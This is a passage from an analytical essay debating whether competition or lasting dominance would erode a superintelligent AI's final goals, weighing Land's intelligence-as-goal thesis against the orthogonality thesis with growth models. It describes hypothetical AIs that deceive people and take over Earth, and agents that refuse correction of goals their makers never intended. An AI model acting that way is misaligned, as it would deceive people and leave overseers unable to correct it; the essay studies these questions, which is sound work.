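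A paperclip maker could also choose to copy itself carelessly, since it would end up with more paperclip makers. But each altered copy might become a rival, and the paperclip maker would have to weigh that risk. An agent that welcomed any powerful successor would count the altered copies as a success.

The main reply is that there would be too few upgrades for this to matter. An AI able to design its own successor is already at least as good at designing AIs as the best humans, and almost any agent would think it worth using a small share of its resources to check a successor that will control everything it owns. Working out how to pass on its goals might take considerable effort, but it would only have to do this once and could then use the same theory for every later upgrade. After a handful of upgrades, it would just copy itself.

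Those who expect the link to last answer that giving an AI the right goal gets harder as the AI gets smarter. A superintelligence could probably do this quickly for a human-level AI, but it might struggle to do it for another superintelligence. If the first superintelligence is a neural network, it may not even know how its own weights produce its goals.

Both sides could be right at different times. While agents are still inventing new kinds of mind, each redesign could change their goals and let careless designers get ahead. Once there is nothing better to invent, agents can keep up by copying themselves exactly. But carelessness gives the greatest advantage when there is unclaimed space to take or an untried design to exploit, which is also when the patient paperclip maker is supposed to be keeping up and waiting.

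If competition keeps shaping goals, it will wear away fanatical devotion to paperclips as well as devotion to human happiness. The surviving agents might resemble an alien species with a changing mixture of values. Many people would prefer that to a universe of paperclips, but not to a future that humans had chosen.

### Could competition produce good values?

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned the assumption that competition eliminates every goal except expansion. Humans are the product of fierce competition, yet they developed friendship, curiosity and a sense of justice. Millidge asked why competition among trillions of AIs shouldn't produce something similar.

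Part of the argument is that competition can sustain variety. Plankton compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for others, so species specialise, and each new species creates openings for more. When one species becomes very common, others do well by evolving to exploit or resist it. Millidge compares this to weaker powers banding together against a would-be conqueror.

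This shows that many ways of life can survive competition, but not that many final goals can, because selection has shaped every kind of plankton to reproduce. Similarly, a universe could contain a million types of pure expander, with some mining comets and others stealing from the miners.

The argument about cooperation is more promising. Groups whose members help each other usually beat individuals who don't, so evolution gave humans affection for their allies and anger at cheats. Culture then turned these feelings into more abstract values such as duty and honour. The race for 100 stars shows how repetition makes cooperation pay. Each civilisation got 50 stars if both went slowly, 30 if both raced, and 70 if it raced alone. Suppose they expect to run many such races, with a probability q after each one that there will be another, and each will race for ever after a single betrayal. Going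 slowly is then at least as good as cheating if

50 / (1 − q) ≥ 70 + 30q / (1 − q)

which is true when q is at least 0.5. If they are more likely than not to meet again, both do best by keeping the peace.

According to Millidge, this depends on the agents having roughly equal power, gaining from dealing with each other, remembering who cheated and being able to punish cheaters. AIs might meet some of these conditions better than humans do, because they could have perfect memories, inspect one another's thoughts and share what they know directly instead of compressing it into words.

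AIs might also fail to meet these conditions. An agent strong enough to destroy its partner after one betrayal faces no future races, so for it q is 0. Agents that care only about paperclips or staples have less to trade than humans, who want many things. AIs might also be clever enough to do without values. Humans follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't calculate the consequences of every theft, whereas an AI with enough computing power could work out the best moment to betray each partner. Millidge accepts that such a world might have plenty of cooperation but no values in the moral philosopher's sense. A pure expander could fit into that world, since keeping bargains can help it grow.

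Even lasting cooperation might exclude anyone with nothing to offer. Tomasik expects powerful agents to keep helping each other in a competitive future, because they benefit from it, but doubts that compassion for animals or other powerless beings will survive. Carlsmith makes a similar point about markets, which serve people's wishes in proportion to how much they can spend. Humans who owned little and worked more slowly than AIs would be in a weak position in either kind of society.

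Millidge suggests two ways to keep humans inside the coalition. One is to start as many AIs as possible with values that overlap with ours, so that they have reason to unite against any paperclip maker. The other is to connect human brains directly to AIs, so that people can take part at roughly the same speed. The brain connections would need technology that doesn't exist. Building many friendly AIs is closer to what developers already attempt, but it would protect humans only as long as those AIs, or enough of their successors, still cared about them.

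## Does keeping a fixed goal slow an agent down?

Shulman estimates that carrying a goal might slow a space probe by one part in a trillion, but he counts only the extra instructions on board. An agent that keeps redesigning its own mind also has to make sure each new version still wants the same thing. Accelerationists argue that this takes so much effort that the agent will lose to one that only wants to become more intelligent.

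### Land on intelligence as the winning goal

Land made the argument in short posts on his blog, Xenosystems. In *Against Orthogonality* he treats the improvement of intelligence as the greatest of the Omohundro drives, and claims that an intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will outcompete one that serves any other end. The idea is that a smarter mind is better at making itself smarter, so an agent that spends a year on something else loses both that year's improvements and the later ones they would have led to.

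In *Stupid Monsters*, Land argues that a superintelligent paperclip maker isn't realistic. He says that a mind thinks only if something drives it to, and that an advanced mind also works on itself, so it would examine its goals as well as the means to them. He points out that evolution failed to make humans devote themselves to spreading their genes, and that Moses had little more success in getting people to follow the commandments. He also notes that large, independent brains were absent for most of the history of life, and takes this as a sign that it is very hard to make a mind serve an outside purpose.

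A simpler explanation for the rarity of large brains is that they use a lot of energy and may not benefit animals enough to justify that until the animals live in groups and learn from one another. Evolution also had no foresight and could not check what its creatures wanted, so its failure is weak evidence about an agent that can check.

*Will-to-Think* starts from a familiar thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he now opposes killing. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land sees only two choices, and thinks that anyone who refuses the pill trusts something more than intelligence. For him, the practical question is which side will win.

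One reader objected that Gandhi has other options. He could look for a different pill that is less likely to change his values, or first work out what it would mean to preserve them. This is sensible if he has plenty of time, but if a rival takes the first pill on offer, Gandhi falls behind while he looks for a better one.

Pollack replies to Land that if nature has no purposes, people are free to choose any goal, including the health and happiness of human societies. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks we ought to serve intelligence, but it doesn't rebut the prediction that those who serve it will outcompete those who don't.

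Others also argue from selection but expect a different kind of agent to win. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* argues that every agent's only ultimate goal is to exist in a competitive world. Thinking also uses energy, so where the supply is fixed, selection may favour agents that are only just clever enough to copy themselves. Land's sympathisers answer that intelligent agents make up for the energy they use by finding new supplies, as humans have done, but this works only while there are more to find.

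### Translating the goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* gives a more specific account of where the cost comes from. It lists five things that a paperclip maker would have to do:

1. Learn enough science and strategy to beat everyone else.
2. Keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its picture of the world changes.
3. Go on treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that it acquired the goal by accident.
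4. Resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive.
5. Defend itself against rivals that pursue general power directly.

A pure expander also has to learn science and defend itself, so those tasks don't put the paperclip maker at a disadvantage. Learning that a goal arose by accident doesn't slow an agent down unless it makes the agent care less about the goal. People who know that evolution gave them a taste for sugar still enjoy cake. A fixed goal could still slow the agent down because the agent has to keep its concept of the goal coherent and turn down useful changes.

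The essay focuses on the concept of a paperclip, which describes objects at human scale. An agent that understands the world in terms of quantum fields, or whatever replaces them, has to keep working out which arrangements count as paperclips. The essay calls the extra machinery this requires a "translation layer" and argues that a rival without one can optimise "more directly over what is actually there".

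The paperclip maker may not need this machinery during the race. It needs energy, computers and rockets, just as its rival does, and it can make most decisions about those without knowing whether a tiny loop of carbon atoms is a paperclip. It could store the old definition, along with a copy of the mind that understood it, and translate the definition once the race is over. It would then have to account for every change in its concepts at once, and might make a mistake. That would leave it with fewer paperclips, but it wouldn't affect the outcome of the race.

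A pure expander also has to translate its concepts. "Intelligence" and "power" are no more basic to physics than paperclips are, and an expander that splits into a million copies or merges with another agent has to decide what counts as its own growth. But competition can help with these decisions. If a hundred expanders interpret "growth" in a hundred ways, the one whose interpretation leads to the most actual growth will end up with most of the resources. Competition doesn't correct mistakes about what counts as a paperclip in this way. This favours expansion as a goal, though it doesn't help the other 99 expanders.

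Some goals should be harder than others to translate when an agent changes its concepts. *Beliefs Are Chosen to Serve Goals* points out that any agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to compress what it knows, and some concepts will be too large to fit. The concept of a paperclip is surely small enough, but a full account of what makes human lives go well might take up far more space, so it could take more work to translate.

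A fixed goal can also save effort. *Orthogonality Is Expensive* summarises Beren Millidge's argument that a mind equally good at pursuing every possible goal would need an impractically large amount of resources. An agent saves effort on recurring problems by working out an answer once and reusing it, so one that has only ever wanted paperclips could organise its whole mind around them. But a pure expander could organise its mind around growth, which would be useful throughout the race, whereas skill at making paperclips is useful mainly afterwards.

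### Four separate costs

An agent that keeps its goal may have to check its successors, translate the goal into new concepts, refuse useful changes to itself and deploy new systems later than its rivals. These disadvantages overlap, since spending a month checking a successor also delays its deployment by a month, but some are much easier to reduce than others.

Suppose an agent takes 12 months to design each new version of itself and another month to check that version's goals. Each generation then takes 13 months, so the agent improves about 8% more slowly than a rival that skips the check. If it could run the checks while designing, it would lose only the computing power they used, and no time. Translation may take almost no time or computing power during the race if the agent can put it off.

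How much growth an agent loses by protecting its goal depends on which upgrades it has to refuse. Suppose 100 upgrades are available and each speeds up growth by 1%. An agent that refuses five of them because they would alter its goal grows about 5% more slowly than a rival that takes them all. But if one of the five would have doubled its growth rate, the agent grows less than half as fast as the rival. It might find a safe substitute for that upgrade, but one may not exist.

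In a 2013 online exchange, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, described why careful developers might deploy their systems later than others. In his account, AI progress comes in spurts, each with a new architecture. Much of the work of keeping an AI under control depends on the architecture, so nobody can do it far in advance. After each spurt, careful developers have to stop and work out how to control the new systems, while people who see no problem, or who think their own values are simple and easy to pass on, deploy immediately.

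Wei Dai argued that because AIs are easy to copy, even a short delay could let uncontrolled ones take over most of the economy. Secure property rights would protect what careful people already owned, but most new wealth would go to others. Wei Dai suggested that only a singleton could prevent this.

The delays matter more if they add up. Suppose a new architecture arrives ten times, the careful developers lose three months each time, and their rivals double in size every year. If the careful developers can copy their rivals' latest work, so that they are never more than three months behind, their rivals are only about 1.2 times as large. If the delays add up to 30 months, their rivals end up 5.7 times as large. If the rivals doubled every month instead, they would be 8 times as large in the first case and about a billion times as large in the second.

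### How a small cost compounds

Suppose that preserving its goal costs an agent a fraction c of its growth rate. Its rival grows at a rate g, and the agent grows at (1 − c)g. By the time the rival has grown by a factor G, the agent has grown by G^(1 − c). If they started equal, the rival is ahead by a factor of

G / G^(1 − c) = G^c

This is the earlier growth formula with time removed. The lead depends on how much the rival has grown, however many years that took.

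| Growth lost (c) | Lead when the rival has grown 1,000-fold | Lead at a billion-fold | Lead at 10^30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| 1% | 1.07 | 1.23 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 7.9 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 32 | 32,000 | 10^15 |

If an agent and its rival start equal, and keeping a fixed goal slows the agent's growth rate by 1%, the agent still holds 45% of what the two own after the rival has grown a billion-fold. With a 10% slowdown, it holds 11%. Growth could go well beyond a billion-fold. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts of power, and the sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. If the rival grew by that factor, it would own about 1.4 times as much as the agent after a 1% slowdown, and about 21 times as much after a 10% slowdown.

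These leads fall far short of the defeat that Land predicts. For a rival to have a thousand times as much as the agent after growing a billion-fold, c would have to be a third. The paperclip maker in the original growth example lost a third of its growth only because it spent a third of its surplus on paperclips. Merely remembering to make them later should use much less of the surplus.

The slowdown from keeping a fixed goal, c, might also shrink over time. If c is 10% until the rival has grown a thousand-fold and zero after that, the rival's lead stops growing at a factor of 2. If each smarter successor is harder to check than the last, c rises instead, and the table understates the rival's lead.

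### When a small lead is enough

The formula is misleading if the winner takes everything. Suppose the first agent to grow a billion-fold can stop all the others. That takes about 30 doublings, so at one doubling a year, an agent that grows 1% slower reaches that size between three and four months late and gets nothing. But starting with 23% more resources would have made up for the delay, and real rivals are rarely so evenly matched that a 1% difference in growth rate would decide the race.

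War can magnify a small lead in the same way. Economists sometimes model war by making each side's chance of winning proportional to its resources raised to some power m. If the rival has 1.23 times as much as the agent, the rival wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 89% of the time when m is 10. So a 1% disadvantage from keeping a fixed goal could matter a great deal if small advantages decide wars.

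Selection can also continue after growth has stopped. Suppose agents have filled the solar system, but their machines keep wearing out, and whoever builds a replacement first gets the site. If the ratio of the pure expander's sites to the paperclip maker's rises by 1% each round, then after 1,000 rounds it will be about 21,000 times what it was at the start, even though the total number of sites hasn't changed.

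Land's argument is strongest in this situation, because the competition has no natural end and any disadvantage, however small, is eventually fatal. But the argument holds only if agents can't hold on to their sites. If each could keep its site while replacing a worn-out machine, a slow builder would lose some production but no territory.

### Wanting intelligence as a means

The usual reply to Land is that an agent can pursue intelligence without wanting it for its own sake. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes an alien that pays people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People could work out how to make a lot of paperclips without any special difficulty, although hardly any of them care about paperclips for their own sake. Arbital's strong form of the thesis says that there is no extra difficulty in creating an intelligent agent that pursues a given goal, beyond the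 difficulty of the goal itself. If so, a mind that did care about paperclips should be able to see that it needs more intelligence, and seek it as eagerly as Land's agent would.

The 2026 essay defending Land accepts that a paperclip maker could do science and hoard computing power "for now", but argues that selection also tests whether an agent's motives survive reflection, new concepts and surprises. Its evidence is human history, in which an urge to explore the next valley grew into a project to map the cosmic microwave background, and the desire for status somehow led to category theory and rockets.

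This is decent evidence that goals change when nobody tries to preserve them, but not that preserving them takes a lot of resources, because early humans didn't try to preserve their interest in valleys in its original form. An agent could need very few resources to preserve its goal and still have good reason to worry about what would happen if it didn't.

A pure expander has to protect its goal too. If it builds a successor that cares about staples, or that puts its own growth ahead of the expander's, it has failed by its own standards. It therefore has to do some checking, and only the difference between the growth it loses this way and the growth the paperclip maker loses affects the race. If the paperclip maker loses 10% of its growth and the expander loses 8%, the expander's lead after growing a billion-fold is a factor of about 1.6, instead of the 7.9 it would be if the expander lost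 none.

Land could reply that no individual expander needs to keep its goal, as long as some lineage keeps getting more intelligent. But the earlier example of the careless copiers suggests that even the fastest-growing lineage will take some care in copying.

These costs matter most for deciding which agent becomes dominant, since a dominant agent can afford to be slow.

### A middle position

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor rejects both Land's view and the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence and goals are orthogonal, an agent can become smarter without any tendency for its goals to change. In the view Land calls "diagonal", agents converge on the same goals as their intelligence increases. Taylor thinks the relationship is oblique, meaning that goals tend to change as agents become smarter but don't all end up the same.

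Part of the argument is that a smarter agent needs more consistent preferences. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. A trader could keep swapping one drink for another, charging them a penny each time, until they had no money left. An agent with preferences like these has to change some of them to avoid such losses, so refusing to change any would put it at a disadvantage.

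Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are hard to separate. Suppose one agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance of rain and cares equally about what happens in wet and dry weather. Another thinks the chance is 2/3 but cares half as much about what happens in wet weather as in dry. The first agent gives wet and dry weather weights of 1/2 each. The second gives them weights of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. Both agents weight wet and dry weather equally, so they always make the same choices. If an agent's behaviour doesn't show which part is belief and which is value, it may be hard to update one and freeze the other.

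An algorithm called logical induction shows how a mind could change without converging. It estimates the probabilities of mathematical statements by running a market in which many small programs place bets. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, and the market could settle on almost any probability for them, which counts against Land's single end point. But these probabilities shift to fit its other probabilities as the market learns, so they don't behave like a fixed goal.

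Like the 2026 essay, Taylor worries about changes in concepts. Known methods for translating a goal into a new picture of the world seem unsatisfactory, and paperclips look like a natural thing to care about only at roughly the human level of intelligence. Taylor adds that people often revise their values as they think more. For example, those who have thought a lot about personal identity are more likely to accept that a perfect upload of someone would be conscious.

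These arguments make a good case that human goals would change if humans became much more intelligent. They are less convincing about an agent that already has consistent preferences and works hard to keep them. Taylor guesses that intelligence and goals are about 3 degrees apart, which is almost Land's diagonal, but says it isn't clear what this number measures. Taylor also compares influencing the future to steering a boat in a current, where ignoring the current and drifting with it are both bad plans.

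Wei Dai commented that as long as superintelligences don't all end up with the same values, giving them good ones is as important as ever. That seems right even if their different values would lead them to act similarly for a long time. Taylor thinks a friendly AI and a paperclip maker would agree on most priorities for millions of years, such as building computers and colonising the galaxy, and disagree mainly about what to do afterwards. But what they did afterwards would decide whether the galaxy contained happy people or paperclips.

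If Taylor is right, how much preserving a goal slows an agent down depends on how strictly the agent interprets the goal. A paperclip maker that let its idea of a paperclip change with its understanding of physics would probably lose less speed than one that insisted on steel wire, but it would also keep less of its original goal. An agent would have to decide how much speed to give up to preserve more of its goal.

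### Measuring the cost

The essay defending Land names results that would count against it, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets through major changes in their concepts, or agents that optimise for intelligence routinely losing to agents with narrow goals. The investment-fund experiments described earlier didn't test either of these, or measure how much ability a model loses by having fixed values.

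Amaral and Aschheim (2025), in *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, come closer to measuring that. They trained four small language models to adopt the persona of a cautious scientist and tested them repeatedly during training. One test used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Another measured how much prompts designed to steer the model changed its tendency to refuse requests. The researchers called the result "refusal elasticity", and defined it as

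1 − 2 × (average distance of the refusal rates from their mean)

A higher score means more stable behaviour, despite the name. If a model refused 90% of requests under one prompt and 50% under another, the mean would be 70%, each rate would be 20 percentage points from it, and the score would be 0.6.

| Model | Average science score | Change from first to last test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 30.7% | 0.00 points |
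| Gemma, 2 billion | 73.0% | −0.33 points |
| Llama, 3 billion | 61.3% | +4.01 points |
| Llama, 8 billion | 63.6% | 0.00 points |

The worst result, a drop of 0.33 points, is equivalent to one more wrong answer in 300. Amaral and Aschheim nevertheless conclude that small models lose performance. Their smallest model was unstable during training, but its net change was zero. It also had little ability to lose, since random guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%. The largest model's score jumped by about 12 points and then fell back. The researchers tested it only five times and attribute the swings to the compressed, low-precision format in which they trained it.

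It is also unclear how firmly the persona took hold. Gemma's stability score rose from about 47% to 64% within 20 training steps but fell back to near its starting level by step 75. The 3-billion-parameter Llama's score rose from about 17% to over 80%, partly because the model had started adding more disclaimers.

The experiment therefore gives no sign of a large disadvantage, but it measured the effect of acquiring a persona once, and sounding like a cautious scientist isn't the same as having a final goal. Land's argument is about the disadvantage of keeping a final goal through many rounds of self-improvement, and a 1% disadvantage of that kind would be too small for a test like this to detect.

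A consistent character may even make a model more capable. Amaral and Aschheim cite earlier work in which training models to follow instructions reliably also made them better at unfamiliar tasks. They predict, but haven't tested, that once a model's preferences are firmly established, reversing them will take more and more training and increasingly damage its other abilities. If they're right, an agent built like these models might lose less by keeping its goal than by replacing it.

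### The race as a filter

A singleton can protect a final goal only if an agent with that goal becomes the singleton. Suppose 100 agents start with equal resources. One is a pure expander that does nothing to preserve a goal, and the other 99 grow at a 10% lower rate because they preserve theirs. Suppose also that when the race ends, each agent's chance of becoming the singleton equals its share of all resources. The expander's chance is 1% at the start, 2% if the race ends when it has grown a thousand-fold, 7% at a billion-fold and 91% at 10^30-fold.

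If the other goals slow growth by only 1%, the expander's chance is still just 2% after 10^30-fold growth. So a short race filters goals less than a long one, and a race between agents whose goals barely slow their growth may hardly filter them at all. Length here means total growth, so one year of monthly doubling filters as much as 12 years of yearly doubling.

The race also selects among agents that aren't pure expanders. Suppose one agent wants paperclips and loses 1% of its growth rate, while another wants people to flourish and loses 10%, because its goal is harder to translate and its successors take longer to check. If they start equal, the paperclip maker will have about six times as much by the time a rival that loses no growth has grown a billion-fold. So even if the singleton that emerged from a long race wasn't a pure expander, it might have a simple, patient goal that nobody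 would have chosen.

Ending the race early also leaves developers less time to check their AIs. If the race lasts only a year, a three-month check takes up a quarter of it, so developers are under strong pressure to skip the check. The winner might then be an AI with a goal its developer never intended, and it would win before competition had much chance to remove that goal.

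## Would a singleton still be pushed to value intelligence for itself?

Suppose a paperclip maker has won the race and has no rivals left. Land's defenders have an answer for this case too. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that being a singleton is "not a retirement plan", because holding on to power for ever is an extremely hard problem. The argument seems to be:

1. A permanent ruler has to spot new threats, manage the solar system, repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for dangers it can't fully model.
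2. These tasks demand a great deal of intelligence, and they never end.
3. An agent that always needs more intelligence will come to want it for its own sake.

Therefore, even an agent without rivals ends up with Land's goal.

The essay states the first two steps but leaves the reader to infer the third. Without the third step, the argument shows only that a ruler would have a lot to do. The essay also concedes that its view would be "much less comforting" if a singleton locked in a simple goal before selection could act.

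### Does Land discuss singletons?

Land hardly discusses singletons in his posts on orthogonality. His argument that self-improving minds will win assumes that there are rivals.

Land comes closer in a blog post about Darwinism, where he claims that whatever escapes the struggle for survival degenerates, including whole societies. This would apply to a singleton, but he presents it as an iron law and gives no argument about singletons in particular.

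In another post, Land considers an AI that answers questions and wants only to have its reward button pressed. It wins people's trust, and when they ask it to cure a disease, it gives them the design for a virus that is really a tiny machine it controls. It then takes over the Earth and protects the button from every threat, even the sun's eventual expansion. This AI is a singleton with an extremely simple goal. Land urges it to ignore the button and turn the solar system into computers for its own improvement, but he doesn't explain why it would take his advice.

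One critic of Land objected that a world government could, in principle, decide not to let selection determine the future. A defender replied that the only alternative to selection was total stagnation. The critic answered that people already test ideas in their heads and discard the bad ones without anyone dying, and that a mind can learn most new mathematics without changing its values. This seems right. A singleton can test a thousand designs for a power station and keep the best one without any of the designs needing goals.

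### Ever more intelligence, or only enough?

In a race, an agent has to keep up with rivals that are becoming more intelligent. Most of a singleton's problems wouldn't get harder in this way. Deflecting asteroids or repairing power stations, for example, would take no more intelligence in a million years than it does today. The singleton's descendants could become more intelligent, but only if it made them so or failed to stop them. The singleton would therefore be responsible for much of its own need for more intelligence.

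A singleton may still find those descendants harder to police than it expects. One commenter on the essay imagines an AI that is expert at making paperclips but overestimates its ability to train other systems to share its goal. The commenter thinks that today's very capable models are poor at directing other AIs. A singleton like this would have to get better at supervision, even if it already knew all the engineering it needed.

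Intelligence also uses time, energy and computing power. Bostrom notes that an agent might prefer to have less of it when it would use too much of these resources. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* makes the same point about machines. If becoming smarter takes a lot of time and computing power for little benefit, a rational agent may do better to use the intelligence it already has or buy better sensors. *No Basic AI Drives* likewise describes self-improvement as a resource an agent can use, not a requirement of every goal.

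According to Bostrom, getting smarter is especially valuable to an agent that could become the first superintelligence and so gain a decisive advantage. On this account, the pressure to become smarter may be strongest just before an agent gains that advantage.

But Bostrom also gives a reason why a singleton might never stop adding to its defences. As technology improves, collecting resources gets easier, so another safeguard may be worth building even if it hardly helps. He imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use any amount of spare resources checking and rechecking the count. This supports the claim that a ruler's work never ends, but the agent's final goal is still only to have 32 paperclips.

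### Needing something without wanting it for itself

Most people have to file tax returns to stay out of trouble, but Bostrom observes that nobody would normally say they have a drive to do so. People can file every year for fifty years without coming to value it for its own sake.

Land would say that thinking is different, because a mind has to be motivated to think before it can think about anything else. One sympathetic reader of Land accepts this but points out that the motive needn't be a final goal. A paperclip maker could keep choosing to improve its mind until near the end of the universe, and only then start making paperclips. The reader treats this as a borderline case for Land's theory, since the paperclip maker wants to think but eventually stops.

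A simple model suggests when it would stop. Suppose the agent has T years in total and can either improve itself or make paperclips, but not both at once. If each year of improvement raises its rate of production by about 1%, and it spends t years improving, the number of paperclips it makes is proportional to

e^(0.01t) × (T − t)

This is largest when T − t is 100, so an agent with a billion years would spend all but the last century getting smarter. If improvement had sharply diminishing returns, so that production rose only with the tenth root of t, the agent would stop improving itself after an eleventh of its time, or about 91 million years.

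In the first case, the agent would behave like Land's ideal intelligence for 99.99999% of its existence. Until its last century, an observer could easily conclude that it valued intelligence for its own sake.

Another commenter makes a similar point about self-preservation. Suppose Land is right that every agent ultimately wants only things like its own survival. An agent that wants to preserve itself as "the one that makes sure there are paperclips" will still act just as if paperclips were its final goal.

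For some goals, it is less clear whether intelligence is valued for itself or only as a means. One critic of the essay suggests that wanting to be friends with someone forever partly means wanting both friends to keep growing, because a friendship that never changed would become dull. A singleton that cared about friendship might therefore want ever more intelligence as part of its goal. It would still not be a pure expander, since it would refuse to sacrifice its friend to get smarter.

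### How a means might become an end

Pollack finds it plausible that, if nature is all there is, our highest values began as means. Love, loyalty and justice helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and we now care about them for themselves. This change happened through selection, because people who cared strongly about these things left more descendants. Carlsmith likewise suggests that agents who start to value useful things for their own sake may gain a competitive advantage. In a singleton, some other process would have to make agents value useful things for their own sake.

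**Habit** might lead a singleton to value intelligence for itself. Someone who saves for retirement can come to love the savings and never spend them, even though people who spend their savings aren't replaced by people who don't. In the investment-fund experiments described earlier, language models similarly tended to stick to a temporary goal after pursuing it for a long time. A singleton whose working AIs had spent a million years building computers might have trouble getting them to stop.

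**Learned shortcuts** could have the same effect. A chess program can't calculate every game to the end, so it may use a rule such as "a queen is worth nine pawns". The rule is only a means to winning, so the program gives up a queen when it finds a forced checkmate. But if it never looked far enough ahead to find one, it would play as though queens were the point of the game. A paperclip maker could have a rule that more computing power is always good. The rule would be correct for most of the paperclip maker's existence, giving it little practice at noticing exceptions.

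One of Land's defenders raises another possibility, that **part of the mind takes over**. Suppose one component scores possible futures by how many paperclips they contain, while the components that make plans get smarter. The planners might develop drives of their own and find ways around the scorer, much as people evolved to reproduce but use contraception. This requires the scorer to stay stupid while the rest of the mind improves, which a careful singleton could try to prevent.

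These processes don't need rivals, so the claim that only competition can turn means into ends is too strong. They also favour intelligence and resources over, say, staples, because an agent forms its strongest habits around things that help with nearly every task. But an agent that wants to keep its goal can look for such habits and correct them. A singleton can take as long as it likes to do this, because it has no rivals that might win by skipping the corrections.

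An agent might also **change its goal deliberately**, and Bostrom describes several reasons for doing so. For instance, someone may want to become more compassionate, or may decide to have a child knowing they will come to love the child for its own sake. An agent may also drop part of its goal to save storage. Suppose a rule about how to treat aliens takes one unit of resources to store, would be worth 1,000 units if the singleton ever met any, and has a one in a million chance of being needed. The rule's expected value is 0.001 units, less than the one unit needed to store it, so the singleton should delete it.

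None of these is a reason to value intelligence in particular. Deleting rarely used rules would make a complicated goal simpler, but "make paperclips" is already about as simple as a goal can be. Delegation may be the most plausible reason for a singleton to deliberately create agents that value intelligence for itself. If curious researchers make more discoveries, a singleton might build AIs that love knowledge for its own sake and put them in charge of its laboratories. It would then depend on agents that didn't share its final goal.

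### Would the winner notice that its goal is an accident?

The 2026 essay also argues that lasting lock-in is unlikely because the winner would have to be clever enough to conquer the world, yet "oblivious enough to never notice" that its goal was a by-product of training. The essay calls this combination of "Godlike means, buglike ends" highly contradictory.

A superintelligence would surely notice where its goal came from, but it could notice this without giving the goal up. Bostrom calls an agent's reason to keep its final goals "goal-content integrity". An agent uses its current goal to decide whether to change that goal. If it wants only paperclips, and expects to make 10^30 of them by keeping its goal and none by adopting another, it will keep its goal. Learning that a programmer chose paperclips as a joke wouldn't change its decision, because it would still expect the same number of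 paperclips from each option.

Suppose engineers try to build a killer robot, but a misplaced minus sign makes it a pacifist. When the robot discovers the mistake, it has no reason to correct it, because it opposes killing. It can understand what its makers wanted and still refuse to do it.

The essay's evidence from human history fits this reply better than it fits the argument. People learned that evolution had shaped them to leave descendants, and they went on using birth control and building monasteries. They kept the desires evolution had given them while rejecting its "purpose". An AI that resembled them might ignore what its trainers intended and still keep whatever goal it had acquired.

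The argument also counts against Land's own preferred goal. If an agent wants intelligence because selection favoured ancestors that wanted it, that goal is an accident of history too. Land might reply that thinking is special because an agent has to think to judge any goal, including this one, but this only shows that thinking is useful as a means of judging goals.

Goal-content integrity has limits, however. Bostrom says that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what they value. Someone who discovers that they hate the sea only because of a childhood accident may try to get over it, because they also want to travel or to be brave. An AI with many half-understood goals could revise itself in the same way, using some of its goals to judge the others, but an AI with a single clear goal would have no other goal to judge it by.

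The dispute therefore depends partly on what kind of mind wins. Real neural networks may be closer to the jumble, at least at first. If so, the winner's goal might change a lot before it settled, but it could settle on many things besides intelligence. Even an agent that tries to keep its goal can fail.

### Halt or keep learning?

A singleton could try to reduce the risk of such failures by halting technological development, but a threat nobody foresaw might then destroy it. If it keeps learning, it will be better prepared for such threats, but each improvement to its AIs may change their goals.

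Before it stops, the halting singleton must find every natural danger that could end its rule, or at least have defences strong enough to cope with the ones it missed. It also has to prevent anyone else from making discoveries. The essay's point about the demands of ruling seems strongest here, because secret researchers may be working on something the ruler doesn't understand and wouldn't recognise.

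Bostrom suggests a partial halt to technological development. A singleton unsure it would last might avoid inventing anything that would make rebellion easier, or weapons that would make its own collapse more destructive, and no arms race would force it to develop them. It could keep improving its telescopes while banning weapons research. But nobody can always tell in advance what a line of research will lead to. Early research on the atomic nucleus led to the atomic bomb, though the physicists who began it weren't trying to build one.

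The learning singleton must instead get every upgrade right. It needs to understand only the programs it chooses to run, so the proof that no method can predict the behaviour of every possible program does not rule this out. It can pick designs that are unusually easy to check, even if they are slower, because it has no rival to exploit the lost speed. Earlier sections described other safeguards, such as resets and votes.

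It doesn't have to choose between never learning and learning for ever. Suppose a singleton faces a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an unforeseen threat that would end its rule. Each upgrade halves that chance, but has a 1% chance of changing its goal. If it makes n upgrades soon after winning and then halts, its chance of lasting a million years with its goal intact is about

e^(−10 / 2^n) × 0.99^n

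| Upgrades before halting | Chance of lasting a million years with the same goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 100 | 37% |

In this example, the singleton does best with nine upgrades. To last a billion years, a thousand times longer, it would need only ten more, and those 19 upgrades would give it an 81% chance. The numbers are invented, and real upgrades might do less good or be harder to check as the AIs got smarter. But the example shows how a singleton could need much more intelligence than it started with and still reach a point where more would harm it.

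A singleton that aimed to rule forever could not accept a constant level of risk, however small, because it would eventually lose power. It would have to make each upgrade less risky than the last, or reach a state in which new threats stopped appearing.

### Would technological maturity end the dilemma?

At technological maturity, a singleton would have little reason to design smarter successors. Secret researchers would be less dangerous, since they could hardly invent anything the singleton didn't already have. Aliens wouldn't have better technology either, though they might control more stars.

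To reach the point where nothing is left to discover, the singleton would first have to go through the early upgrades with its goal intact. It would also have to know when it had reached that point. A long period without discoveries might mean that nothing was left to find, or that its scientists all shared a blind spot.

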